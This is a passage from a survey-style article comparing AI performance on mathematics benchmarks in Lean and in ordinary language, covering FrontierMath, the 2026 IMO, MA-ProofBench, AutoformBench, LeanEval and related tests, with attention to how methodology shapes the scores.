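Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify results on private problems and that some companies may get special access. Both objections apply to FrontierMath. Before the revision, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 items, and only Epoch AI had the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the rest, though the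 difference wasn't statistically significant. The objection about verification is stronger, because few outsiders could have found the errors that Epoch AI corrected in 2026.

### FrontierMath and the IMO in 2026

The main informal competition tests are now saturated. GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent on both the 2026 AIME and HMMT, and MathArena has retired all its competition benchmarks.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a score of 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38 per cent on the original version. Some of the increase may come from the corrections in the revised version, since a model can't get credit for a right answer when the key is wrong.

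In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO with graded proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, people had converted the problems into Lean for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. OpenAI described its 2025 conditions as two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, in a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. IMO coordinators certified Google's result that year, while OpenAI apparently took part unofficially. OpenAI had also declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest, according to a statement by its researcher Noam Brown that Willison reproduces.

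Two Chinese systems received full marks at the 2026 IMO: dots-note-3.0, a language model from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and Celia, an agent from Huawei. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

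The proofs were almost certainly informal. In a statement carried by GMA Network, Xiaohongshu described its result as the first perfect score for a language model under the IMO's "official judging process". Richard Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that this process requires a rigorous argument as well as a correct result.

*Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (中华网, 2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the Huawei agent's score of 42 points. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that the agent converted the problems into formal representations and used tools for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing. But the article describes these as aids to finding a solution and doesn't mention any proofs submitted in Lean.

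## The same problems in Lean and in ordinary language

PutnamBench and the AIME differ in their problems as well as their language, so comparing a model's scores on them can't show how much harder it is to work in Lean. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang and colleagues warn that formal and informal benchmarks "test different objects". A better test uses the same problems in both forms. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2021, and the early ones gave opposite results, largely because they changed more than the language.

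### GPT-f and GPT-3 on problems from MATH

More than half of miniF2F comes from the MATH dataset, so Zheng and colleagues could compare their Lean results with earlier scores on the English questions. GPT-f, working in Lean, proved 51.4 per cent of the algebra problems and 41.7 per cent of the number theory problems. GPT-3, a larger general model that answered in English, had scored 6.0 and 3.9 per cent in the same categories.

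Zheng and colleagues offer this as an approximate measure of the benefit of having a formal system. It is a very rough one, for three reasons:

- GPT-f had trained on Mathlib's proofs specifically to write Lean, while GPT-3 was a general model.
- The Lean scores come from only 70 algebra and 60 number theory problems, without the word problems that Zheng and colleagues had discarded.
- The Lean statements contained the answers, which GPT-3 had to find.

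The supplied answers probably mattered most. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. In English, the model has to work out that the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, or do a long calculation without error. The Lean theorem already includes the answer, 4, and a single arithmetic tactic can confirm it.

Zheng and colleagues' baseline, a program that tried a fixed list of tactics without a language model, supports this explanation. It proved 31.4 per cent of the algebra problems and 30.0 per cent of the number theory problems. Its algebra score was five times GPT-3's, but this does not seem to show that it was five times as good at algebra. GPT-f also did much better on the easy problems, proving 10 of the 11 number theory problems at the lowest level and 2 of the 16 at the highest.

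### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 on Putnam problems

By 2025 the order had reversed. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had general models write English proofs for 114 PutnamBench problems, which human graders then marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost 83 per cent right. The team compared this with the best open Lean prover of the time, Goedel-Prover-V2, whose score on PutnamBench they put at under 19 per cent. (Its usual result, 86 of 644 problems, is 13 per cent.)

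This comparison avoided the worst flaw of the earlier one. Where a problem had a final answer, Dekoninck and colleagues added it to the English text, so the models in both languages were told what to prove. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large general model and Goedel-Prover-V2 is a much smaller specialist, so the gap shows which system was better at Putnam problems but can't show how much either one's score would drop if it switched languages.

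The English score also covers only 114 problems, while the Lean score covers the whole benchmark. Gemini may have seen English solutions in training, but Dekoninck and colleagues consider the gap too large for contamination to explain. This seems right, especially since Goedel-Prover-V2 had 184 attempts at each problem.

They decline to compare their English results with Seed-Prover's 50 per cent in Lean, because Seed-Prover is an agent and their models did not run as agents. That is reasonable, but it leaves the best Lean system of the time out of the headline comparison. Hilbert, which combines the same two models, soon reached 70 per cent in Lean, though with many more attempts. A large part of the gap between English and Lean therefore evidently came from using a model that was weak at mathematics to write the Lean proofs.

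Liu and colleagues' system shows a similar gap on the PutnamBench problems that require an answer. It found 293 of the 340 answers but produced complete Lean proofs for only 19 of the problems. These figures exaggerate how much using Lean lowers performance, because a system can find a correct answer without being able to prove it. But even if only 60 per cent of the answers came with a valid argument, as with o3 in the Open Proof Corpus, the system would have produced about 175 valid arguments, nine times the number of Lean proofs.

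### Testing the same models both ways

A cleaner design tests the same model in both languages. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) did this within a single response. When asked for a Lean proof of an algebra theorem, most models first worked out an argument in English and then translated it. Lean checked the code, and mathematicians separately marked the English arguments from four of the models.

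None of the eight models tested in Lean proved more than 3 of the 100 honours- or graduate-level theorems in FATE-H, even with 64 attempts. None proved any of the 100 harder theorems in FATE-X. The English arguments were correct far more often, although the mathematicians marked only one per theorem. Doctoral students and postdocs in algebra, given half an hour per problem, solved 73 per cent of a sample from FATE-H and 21 per cent of a sample from FATE-X in English. The most common errors the mathematicians found in translation were references to library theorems that don't exist and poor command of Lean.

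*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the two tests separately. The benchmark has 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, integrals and infinite processes. Level I has 100 from undergraduate textbooks, and Level II has 100 from doctoral qualifying exams.

One Level II problem concerns reflexive Banach spaces, a class of spaces that can have infinitely many dimensions. The task is to prove that for any point and any closed convex set, some point of the set is nearest to it. On paper, the proof takes four steps:

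1. Choose a sequence of points in the set whose distances from the given point approach the smallest possible value.
2. Because the space is reflexive, part of this sequence converges in a weak sense.
3. A closed convex set contains all such weak limits, so the limit is in the set.
4. The distance to a weak limit can't exceed the limit of the distances, so the limit is a nearest point.

Steps 2 to 4 each use a standard theorem that a student can cite in a few words. In Lean, a prover has to find each theorem in Mathlib, under its exact name and in a form that fits, or prove it. The Lean statement also makes explicit that the set is not empty, which a reader of the English problem has to assume.

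In the English test, each model wrote one proof per theorem, and GPT-5.5 marked it 0, 0.5 or 1. The table counts only proofs with full marks. In the Lean test, open models had 32 attempts at each theorem, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt and no feedback from Lean.

| Model | Level I, English | Level I, Lean (32 attempts) | Level II, English | Level II, Lean (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
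| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

The gap is very large, and here a difference between models can't explain it. The English scores depend on a model judge, which may accept incorrect proofs. But even if half of GLM-5.1's 90 English proofs were wrong, it would still have 45 correct ones, compared with one in Lean.

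The Lean test was unusually hard, however, because the models couldn't compile anything. A person writing Lean sees an error message within seconds of misremembering a name. Pu and colleagues found that the main causes of failure were invented or misnamed library theorems and unfinished proofs. A model with a compiler and a search tool could have corrected many of the wrong names. GLM-5.1's score therefore shows how well it writes Lean without a compiler. The proprietary models also scored poorly under these conditions. GPT-5.5 did best, with 16 per cent on Level I and 5 per cent on Level II in eight attempts, but Pu and colleagues give no English scores for it.

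### Splitting a Lean score into two chances

These results suggest a simple way to think about a Lean score. To prove a theorem, a model has to find a correct argument and then express it in Lean, so

P(Lean proof) = P(correct argument) × P(Lean proof, given a correct argument)

If a model finds a correct argument for 80 per cent of the problems and can express 25 per cent of those arguments in Lean, it will prove 20 per cent of the problems (0.8 × 0.25). Another model could get the same Lean score by finding correct arguments for 25 per cent of the problems and expressing 80 per cent of them. An English test of the same problems can show which model finds more correct arguments.

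The formula can be applied to Level I of MA-ProofBench, using single-attempt Lean scores because the English test also allows one try. DeepSeek-V3.2 proved 2.09 per cent of the theorems in Lean and 85 per cent in English. Dividing the Lean score by the English score gives a chance of about 2.5 per cent of expressing a correct argument in Lean. GLM-5.1 was slightly better at finding arguments, proving 90 per cent of the theorems in English, but it proved only 0.06 per cent in Lean. Its chance of expressing a correct argument in Lean was therefore less than 0.1 per cent, dozens of times lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's.

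The formula assumes that every Lean proof starts from a correct argument, but automation can make this assumption false. With the tactic that confirms the remainder of 3¹⁰⁰, for example, the model doesn't need to find an argument. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which an early version of Goedel-Prover proved 10.6 per cent of the theorems in Lean but answered only 4.9 per cent of related questions in English. If the English score measured the model's chance of finding an argument, its chance of expressing one in Lean would have to be more than 200 per cent. The model had evidently learned patterns of Lean proof that worked even when it couldn't solve the problem in words.

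Lean and English proofs of the same theorem can also use different methods. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* points out that people often simplify an equation with a clever substitution, while Lean can check it directly by symbolic calculation. A correct English argument may therefore be a poor plan for the Lean proof.

Feedback from Lean causes a different problem. An error message can help the model correct a misspelled name, which affects only the second factor. But an unsolved goal may show that the argument itself has missed a case. The model can then repair the mathematics, so its chance of finding an argument is higher with Lean than without it.

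How much Lean's feedback helps varies widely by model and benchmark. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, gave 14 models either 32 independent attempts at each theorem or up to 32 rounds in which they could revise a failed proof using Lean's messages. On average, revision scored 7.7 points higher than independent attempts on 50 problems from miniF2F, but 1.4 points lower on 50 from miniCTX, whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas introduced just before them. On miniCTX, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points from revision and Gemini 3 Flash lost 24. Each problem is worth two points, so the averages are less reliable than they look, but changes of more than 20 points are hard to attribute to chance. Klingner and colleagues suspect that some models lose track of earlier errors as long messages accumulate.

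Even without feedback, measuring the two factors separately and multiplying the averages can give the wrong success rate. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. A model finds an argument for every easy problem and can express half of those arguments in Lean. It finds an argument for 60 per cent of the hard problems but can express none of them. The averages are 80 and 25 per cent, and their product is 20 per cent. The model would prove 25 per cent of the problems, because the arguments it can express are all for easy problems, for which it always finds an argument.

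### When finding the argument is the obstacle

An agent that can revise its work may fail because it lacks the argument, although MA-ProofBench gives the impression that writing Lean is always the harder part. Chung and colleagues identified nine problems that their agent, Goedel-Architect, had never proved in 4 to 12 runs each when given only the Lean statement. They then gave it an English proof of each problem by Gemini 3.1 Pro and made a similar number of runs with the other settings unchanged. The agent proved all nine, each between one and four times.

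The nine problems were chosen because the agent had failed at them, so it might have solved a few with more runs even without the English proofs. Solving all nine is still strong evidence that the proofs helped. Many of the problems needed an idea about the whole structure, such as a parity argument or a way of counting tiles, which the agent could not work out from the Lean statement.

Asking a model to write the English proof itself can also help. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), three models together passed 20 of 63 Lean tests when they wrote a proof in English first, compared with 10 under another procedure. But on one problem about an integral, all three found the correct argument and still left `sorry` in the Lean file.

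Some specialized provers even do worse with help in English. Yuan and colleagues gave four models a hint for each problem, naming the most useful theorem or idea. The two general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, proved more theorems with the hints, while two early versions of Goedel-Prover proved considerably fewer.

### ProofGap and the steps of a proof

To see more precisely where models fail, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) took textbook solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises and turned each step into a separate Lean theorem, which they call a gap. *ProofGap* contains 26,116 gaps, an average of 8.7 per exercise.

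For each gap, the model receives the facts established so far, but not the English text, and has to prove the next fact in Lean. If a solution shows that a function is increasing and then concludes that it has at most one zero, the second gap includes the first fact as an assumption. Someone else has already found the argument and divided it into steps, so the model only has to justify one of them.

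On a sample of 280 gaps and the 280 exercises they came from, each model had eight attempts at every gap and every complete exercise:

| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
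| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

The best general models could write Lean for most individual steps, so poor Lean can't be the only reason for their low scores on whole exercises. The number of steps doesn't fully explain the scores either. A model that proves 88 per cent of steps would complete about 31 per cent of nine-step exercises if its failures were independent, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 completed fewer, perhaps because a whole exercise also requires a model to choose the intermediate claims and connect them.

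The length limit is another likely cause. Xie and colleagues capped every attempt at 8,192 tokens, whether for one step or a whole exercise, so a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before finishing a long proof. The models also had no feedback from Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores call for some caution because Xie and colleagues also used that model to translate the gaps into Lean.

On the full set, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved only 4.3 per cent of the exercises, but it often made partial progress on the rest. It proved at least one step in 78 per cent of the exercises it failed, and at least half the steps in 23 per cent. Standard tactics, with no language model, could prove 11 per cent of the gaps, so they account for some of this progress but not most of it.

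### How far the gap has closed

Models have reached the maximum score on competition problems both in Lean and in ordinary language, and three general Claude models also have perfect scores on ProofBench. Evidence of any remaining gap between Lean and ordinary language must therefore come from harder theorems.

The best evidence is from *AutoformBench*, which researchers at Meta published in November 2026. Its 341 tasks come from advanced textbooks and courses, and each includes the source's own proof in English. Because the model is given a correct argument, its score almost directly measures the second factor, the chance of expressing an argument in Lean. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks, or 82 per cent, with a limit of $200 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 201, or 59 per cent.

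Giving the models the proof helped very little. When the researchers removed the textbook material, Claude Opus 5 completed 200 tasks instead of 204, and Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 133 instead of 136. They attribute this to how much mathematics current models already know. Strong models rarely fail on theorems of this kind because they lack the argument.

Access to Lean, on the other hand, made an enormous difference. On the 230 tasks with a single theorem to prove, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 70.9 per cent as an agent, but on only 2.6 per cent when it had to write the proof in one go without tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 64.3 to 1.3 per cent. The researchers then removed individual tools on a sample of 72 tasks:

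| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All, in three runs | 43, 44 and 43 | 38, 36 and 38 |
| All except the Mathlib search engine | 44 | 35 |
| All except the two ways of running Lean | 4 | 1 |

These results change how MA-ProofBench should be interpreted. Even a model from July 2026 rarely writes a correct Lean proof of an advanced theorem without compiler feedback. The large improvement is in proofs written when models can compile a draft, read the errors and try again. The gap between Lean and ordinary language will therefore still be wide when a model gets one attempt in each, but much smaller when it can use tools.

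A gap remains under both conditions. GPT-6 Astra failed on 60 tasks even with an English proof for each and a budget of up to $200. *AutoformBench* has no informal test in which models write their own proofs and graders mark them, so it can't report formal and informal scores side by side as MA-ProofBench does.

### Whether the two scores rank models alike

If the models that do best in English also do best in Lean, one kind of benchmark could replace the other for choosing a model. Yuan and colleagues publish enough scores to calculate the correlation, though they don't report it. Their benchmark has 321 university-level problems, 298 of them with Lean statements. They also turned suitable problems into questions with a direct answer, and most into multiple-choice questions about which theorem or method would be useful.

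For example, one theorem gives a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach one of two boundaries. The direct-answer question asks for the formula. The multiple-choice question asks which result would help most, and the answer is the optional stopping theorem.

| System | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with tree search | 16.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |
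| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 13.1% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 11.3% | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 58.0% | 51.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after training on example proofs | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
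| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. For these ten systems, it is 0.01 between the rankings on Lean proofs and direct answers, and −0.23 between those on Lean proofs and multiple choice. With so few systems, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Some systems also searched for proofs with Lean's help while others wrote them without it, so the figures are a poor estimate of the correlation among models given equal tools.

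In the table, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 appears at three stages of training, and its Lean and direct-answer scores rose together at each stage. This relationship disappears across model families, because general models score highest in English while specialized provers do comparatively well in Lean. An overall correlation that mixes the two kinds of model is less informative than these patterns, because it mostly reflects which kinds were included.

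Comparing the rankings can still reveal specific differences between models. On MA-ProofBench, GLM-5.1 ranks above DeepSeek-V3.2 in English but below it in Lean, which suggests that they differ in familiarity with Lean and Mathlib. Similarly, in FATE, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned more accurately in English than the specialist DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but proved only 34.7 per cent of the easiest set of algebra problems in Lean, compared with the specialist's 62.7 per cent. On ProofGap, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 tie on single steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol does better on whole exercises, so the gap must come from planning a long proof, assembling it or fitting it into the token limit. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the better choice for writing complete proofs under those conditions, but these results give no reason to prefer either model for checking steps in an existing argument.

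## Lean benchmarks built from research-level theorems

Most competition problems have fairly short solutions that use familiar mathematics. A research theorem may depend on theory that nobody has written in Lean, so a prover has to build the theory first, and the proof can run to thousands of lines. The prover may also have to construct a mathematical object and prove something about it. Now that PutnamBench and ProofBench are solved, several newer benchmarks test this kind of work.

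### How lean-eval chooses and checks its problems

Lean FRO hosts one of these benchmarks, lean-eval, on the Lean website and dates its launch to June 2026. According to LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a suitable problem is hard but usually not open, and preferably has a public solution in ordinary language. Stating the problem should require mostly definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of extra setup. The aim at launch was for most, but not all, of the problems to be too hard for the publicly available models.

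Anyone can propose a problem for LeanEval, and reviewers decide whether to include it. The organiser prepared many of the problems using AI tools, including Harmonic's Aristotle, and typically dropped any that Aristotle could solve in a single query. LeanEval acknowledges that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard, since the test leaves out problems it could easily solve.

LeanEval's June 2026 catalogue, *Problems*, has 112 main problems and seven test items, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The main problems range from a puzzle on the website Project Euler to Fermat's Last Theorem, and each is worth one point. Many entries include a sketch of a known proof and a note on what Mathlib lacks. For example, Mathlib had no proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, although people had formalized it elsewhere in Lean and in three other proof assistants. For the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem on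 differential equations, *Problems* reports finding no formalization in any other proof assistant. A model may therefore have seen a formal proof of the first theorem in training, but probably not of the second.

Solvers work on their own computers and submit the finished proof. LeanEval's *Submit* explains that the service copies only the proof files into a clean version of the problem, then runs comparator. Problem statements must compile on two versions of Lean. Reservoir notes that the automatic checks do not test whether a statement means the same thing on both versions, and the meaning could differ if a definition in Mathlib has changed.

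The submitter names the system that produced the proof, but the benchmark sets no common budget and people may help, so the leaderboard can't show which system would do best under equal conditions.

### From 45 solved problems to 264

On 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover ranked first on LeanEval, with 45 of the 112 problems solved (40 per cent), including Brouwer's theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria. By late November, LeanEval listed 264 problems as solved by Axiom Prover. The benchmark had apparently grown to 304 problems by then, which would put Axiom Prover's score at 87 per cent.

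The two percentages come from different tests, because the benchmark had nearly tripled in size. Some of the additions are theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, apparently from the dataset that Browning and colleagues formalized. Axiom Prover proved one of these, which states that an algorithm can multiply two n-digit numbers in time proportional to n log n. It also proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a recent theorem of Wang and Zahl about sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

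LeanEval has added a new leaderboard and now labels the one with these totals "legacy". A new submission service, which opened on 2 September 2026, publishes each accepted proof after two months unless the solver chooses to keep it private. Once a proof is public, other teams can copy it and developers can train on it, so the first solution to a problem is better evidence of ability than later ones.

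Solvers may also import code from three outside libraries, including Lean Pool, an archive of finished formalizations. If one of these libraries already contains a proof of a theorem on the list, a valid submission might need little more than an import.

### Milnor's exotic 7-sphere

A result John Milnor published in 1956 shows how much work a short Lean statement can require. The ordinary 7-sphere is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin in eight-dimensional space. Two shapes are homeomorphic if there is a continuous map between them with a continuous inverse, and diffeomorphic if some such map is also smooth in both directions. Milnor found a smooth seven-dimensional shape that is homeomorphic to the 7-sphere but not diffeomorphic to it.

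Mathlib already has all the terms in the statement, which takes only a few lines. The proof sketched in LeanEval's *Milnor's exotic 7-sphere* is much longer when written out in full. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Attach a copy of the 3-sphere to every point of the 4-sphere. The copies can twist in different ways from point to point, which gives a family of seven-dimensional shapes Mₖ, one for each whole number k.
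2. Show that each Mₖ is homeomorphic to the 7-sphere.
3. Define a number λ, a remainder on division by 7, for each shape. To calculate it, choose an eight-dimensional shape whose boundary is the given one, and combine two numbers that describe its structure. Then prove that every choice gives the same remainder and that diffeomorphic shapes have the same λ.
4. Calculate λ. It is 0 for the ordinary sphere and k(k + 1) for Mₖ, so M₁ has λ = 2 and can't be diffeomorphic to the ordinary sphere.

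To write this proof in Lean, a prover would need a theory of twisted families of spheres, homology (an algebraic way of counting holes) and, for step 3, a deep theorem of Friedrich Hirzebruch. Mathlib was far from having all of this. In June, LeanEval's problems still included the first facts a student of the subject learns, such as the classification of loops on a circle by how many times they wind around it. Milnor's theorem was also unsolved then, but Axiom Prover had proved it by late November. LeanEval doesn't require solvers to follow the published proof, so the Lean proof may differ from it.

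### Problems that ask for a construction

Some lean-eval problems leave definitions blank as well as proofs. In one, the solver has to construct the Jacobian of an algebraic curve, a geometric object whose points can be added together. Constructing it is much of the work, so the problem would be far easier if the benchmark supplied the definition.

Because comparator can't check whether a definition is correct, the problem also requires proofs of properties that identify the Jacobian. The most important is that any suitable map from the curve to a similar shape whose points can be added passes through the Jacobian in exactly one way. If a solver defined every Jacobian as a single point, this property would fail for many curves.

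The conditions still allow wrong definitions for some curves, because this property applies only to curves with a point whose coordinates lie in the chosen number system. The curve 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0 has genus 1 but no such point over the rational numbers. A solver could define its genus as 0 and its Jacobian as a single point without violating any of the conditions. Someone has to read an accepted solution's definitions to be sure that it constructs the right object for every curve.

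Another problem is to construct a complex structure on the 6-sphere. The solver has to supply charts, which are maps from parts of the sphere to three-dimensional complex space, and prove that they fit together analytically. Requiring the charts makes the problem no harder than requiring a proof that they exist, because Lean's axiom of choice can produce the charts from an existence proof. Axiom Prover had solved this problem and the Jacobian one by late November.

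### Formalizing a known proof and finding a new one

Most lean-eval problems have published proofs, so a solver can start from a complete argument. Success then shows that the solver can formalize the argument but gives little evidence that it could have found the argument itself.

Formalizing is still a serious test. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that a proof written for people relies on centuries of published work, while a formalization starts from the small part of mathematics already in formal code.

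A problem by Paul Erdős shows the difference between discovering a proof and formalizing one. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart, for some constant C and all large n. OpenAI published a disproof in 2026. LeanEval's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* requires a formal proof of that result, so a solver only has to formalize what OpenAI discovered. The solver must show that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs. This contradicts the conjecture because C/log log n eventually falls below δ, whatever C is.

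Lean FRO reports that the formalization lean-eval received in July 2026 was 1.2 million lines long and written with human involvement. It is about 1,300 times as long as Aleph's average PutnamBench proof. plby's *Erdos90*, a public code repository, contains a model's original Lean proof of the same result and the version prepared for lean-eval.

Much of the work comes from requiring a fixed δ, because OpenAI's argument uses infinite towers of number systems and a large amount of advanced number theory. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a Lean proof of a weaker result, based on a one-page argument by L. Alpöge: for every C, there are arbitrarily large sets with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs. This refutes Erdős's conjecture, and the proof needs only elementary mathematics. Two statements that settle the same question can therefore differ enormously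 in difficulty.

A solution to a LeanEval problem only has to be correct and pass comparator, so a proof of 1.2 million lines earns the same single point as a proof of 50 lines. LeanEval states that it does not aim to measure the ability to write readable or reusable code, or to follow good practice in Lean.

### Three levels of help in Live Lean Triathlon

Solvers on lean-eval can use whatever published mathematics they find, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much a known proof helped. Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, control this by giving the same theorem with different amounts of guidance:

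| Mode | What the prover receives besides the formal statement |
|---|---|
| Bare-Statement | Nothing |
| Sketch-Guided | The main intermediate lemmas, stated in Lean without proofs |
| Blueprint-Guided | A detailed proof in English |

The benchmark has 110 theorems, 93 of them from Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues have complete Lean proofs for 41 and plan to add 20 theorems every six months. The prover has no web access. The harness compiles the prover's files together as a project, so a proof can span several files.

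One example is the Banach–Mazur theorem, the result that every space in a large class of normed spaces has an exact copy inside the space of continuous functions on [0, 1]. The English proof begins with lemmas about compact spaces. A prover in Sketch-Guided mode receives these lemmas already stated in Lean, so it doesn't have to translate them.

Cao and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 8 when given only the statement and 14 when also given either an English proof or a Lean sketch. It reached 14 much faster and more cheaply with the Lean sketch. They conclude that the statement-only results show the limits of searching without guidance.

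That conclusion fits Claude better than DeepSeek v4 Pro. With guidance, DeepSeek did about as well as Claude, but from the bare statement it eventually solved more theorems than Claude had with a sketch. DeepSeek worked much more slowly and kept trying, while Claude tended to stop early, which may partly explain Claude's lower score on bare statements. Small differences between the modes also mean little with only 20 theorems.

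The English proofs were unusually good guides because Cao and colleagues tested drafts on an AI agent, rewriting and retesting the text wherever a gap or an ambiguity made the agent fail. A prover working from an ordinary research paper would probably gain less.

### Writing the statement as well as the proof in FormalTCS

In all of these tests, the prover receives a finished formal statement. *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests the steps before that statement. It uses 143 theorems in theoretical computer science, each from a different paper accepted at one of four leading conferences in 2025 or 2026. The reference proofs in Lean average 1,888 lines, about twice the length of Aleph's PutnamBench proofs.

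FormalTCS has four tasks:

1. Expand a short summary of a result into a full theorem in English.
2. Translate the English theorem into Lean.
3. Outline a proof in English.
4. Prove the Lean statement.

Each task starts from material that experts have checked, so a mistake in one task doesn't affect the next. A language model marks the English work out of 100. For the two Lean tasks, models have eight attempts at each theorem, and the score is a percentage of theorems.

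| Model | English theorem | Lean statement | English proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 11.2% | 68.7 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.4 | 10.5% | 67.9 | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.0 | 9.1% | 65.7 | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8 | 8.4% | 63.8 | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7 | 2.1% | 55.3 | 7.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that translating theorems into Lean is the most severe bottleneck. The gap between the two Lean columns is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they judge translations with BEq+, the program that accepted only 48.3 per cent of correct translations in an earlier test. If it were equally strict here, Claude Opus 5's true rate of correct translation would be about 23 per cent, not far below its rate for proofs. BEq+ may be even stricter on research theorems, since two correct translations can define the paper's concepts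 differently, and automatic tactics may fail to prove them equivalent.

GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reference proofs lemma by lemma, following the original paper and a plan that experts had checked, and the experts then reviewed and repaired the drafts. This process produced proofs of all 143 theorems, but the same model proved only 38 when it received just the Lean statement. The experts' corrections explain part of the difference, but the paper's argument and the division into lemmas must have helped a great deal.

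Wang and colleagues also had models propose, formalize and prove new results. Of 64 proposed claims, only 6 passed both the experts' assessment and the Lean check. Models could often prove their claims, but experts judged most of the claims to have little novelty.

### What earlier lemmas are worth in TheoremBench

A proof in a real Lean project usually cites lemmas that come just before it. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such lemmas help in proving nearly 100 classical theorems, such as those on a well-known list of 100 that people have tried to formalize. All the theorems in the benchmark already had Lean proofs.

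In the plain version of the benchmark, the prover receives only the final theorem and must prove it from Mathlib. In the easier version, the prover can assume the earlier results that the theorem's known proof uses. Pham and colleagues also turned these supporting lemmas into separate test items, for a total of 1,142.

With 64 attempts at each main theorem, four small provers had these scores:

| Prover | Theorem alone | With earlier results as assumptions |
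|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 57 theorems appearing in both versions, which would mean DeepSeek's score rose from 3 theorems to 15. Three provers tied without the extra assumptions but had clearly different scores with them, so the plain test did not show a difference in how well they could use existing results.

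Still, DeepSeek failed on nearly three-quarters of the theorems even though someone else had chosen the lemmas. Pham and colleagues tested no large general models. The best of these would probably do much better, but their scores would be harder to interpret because the original Lean proofs may be in their training data.

### Tests of library-quality code

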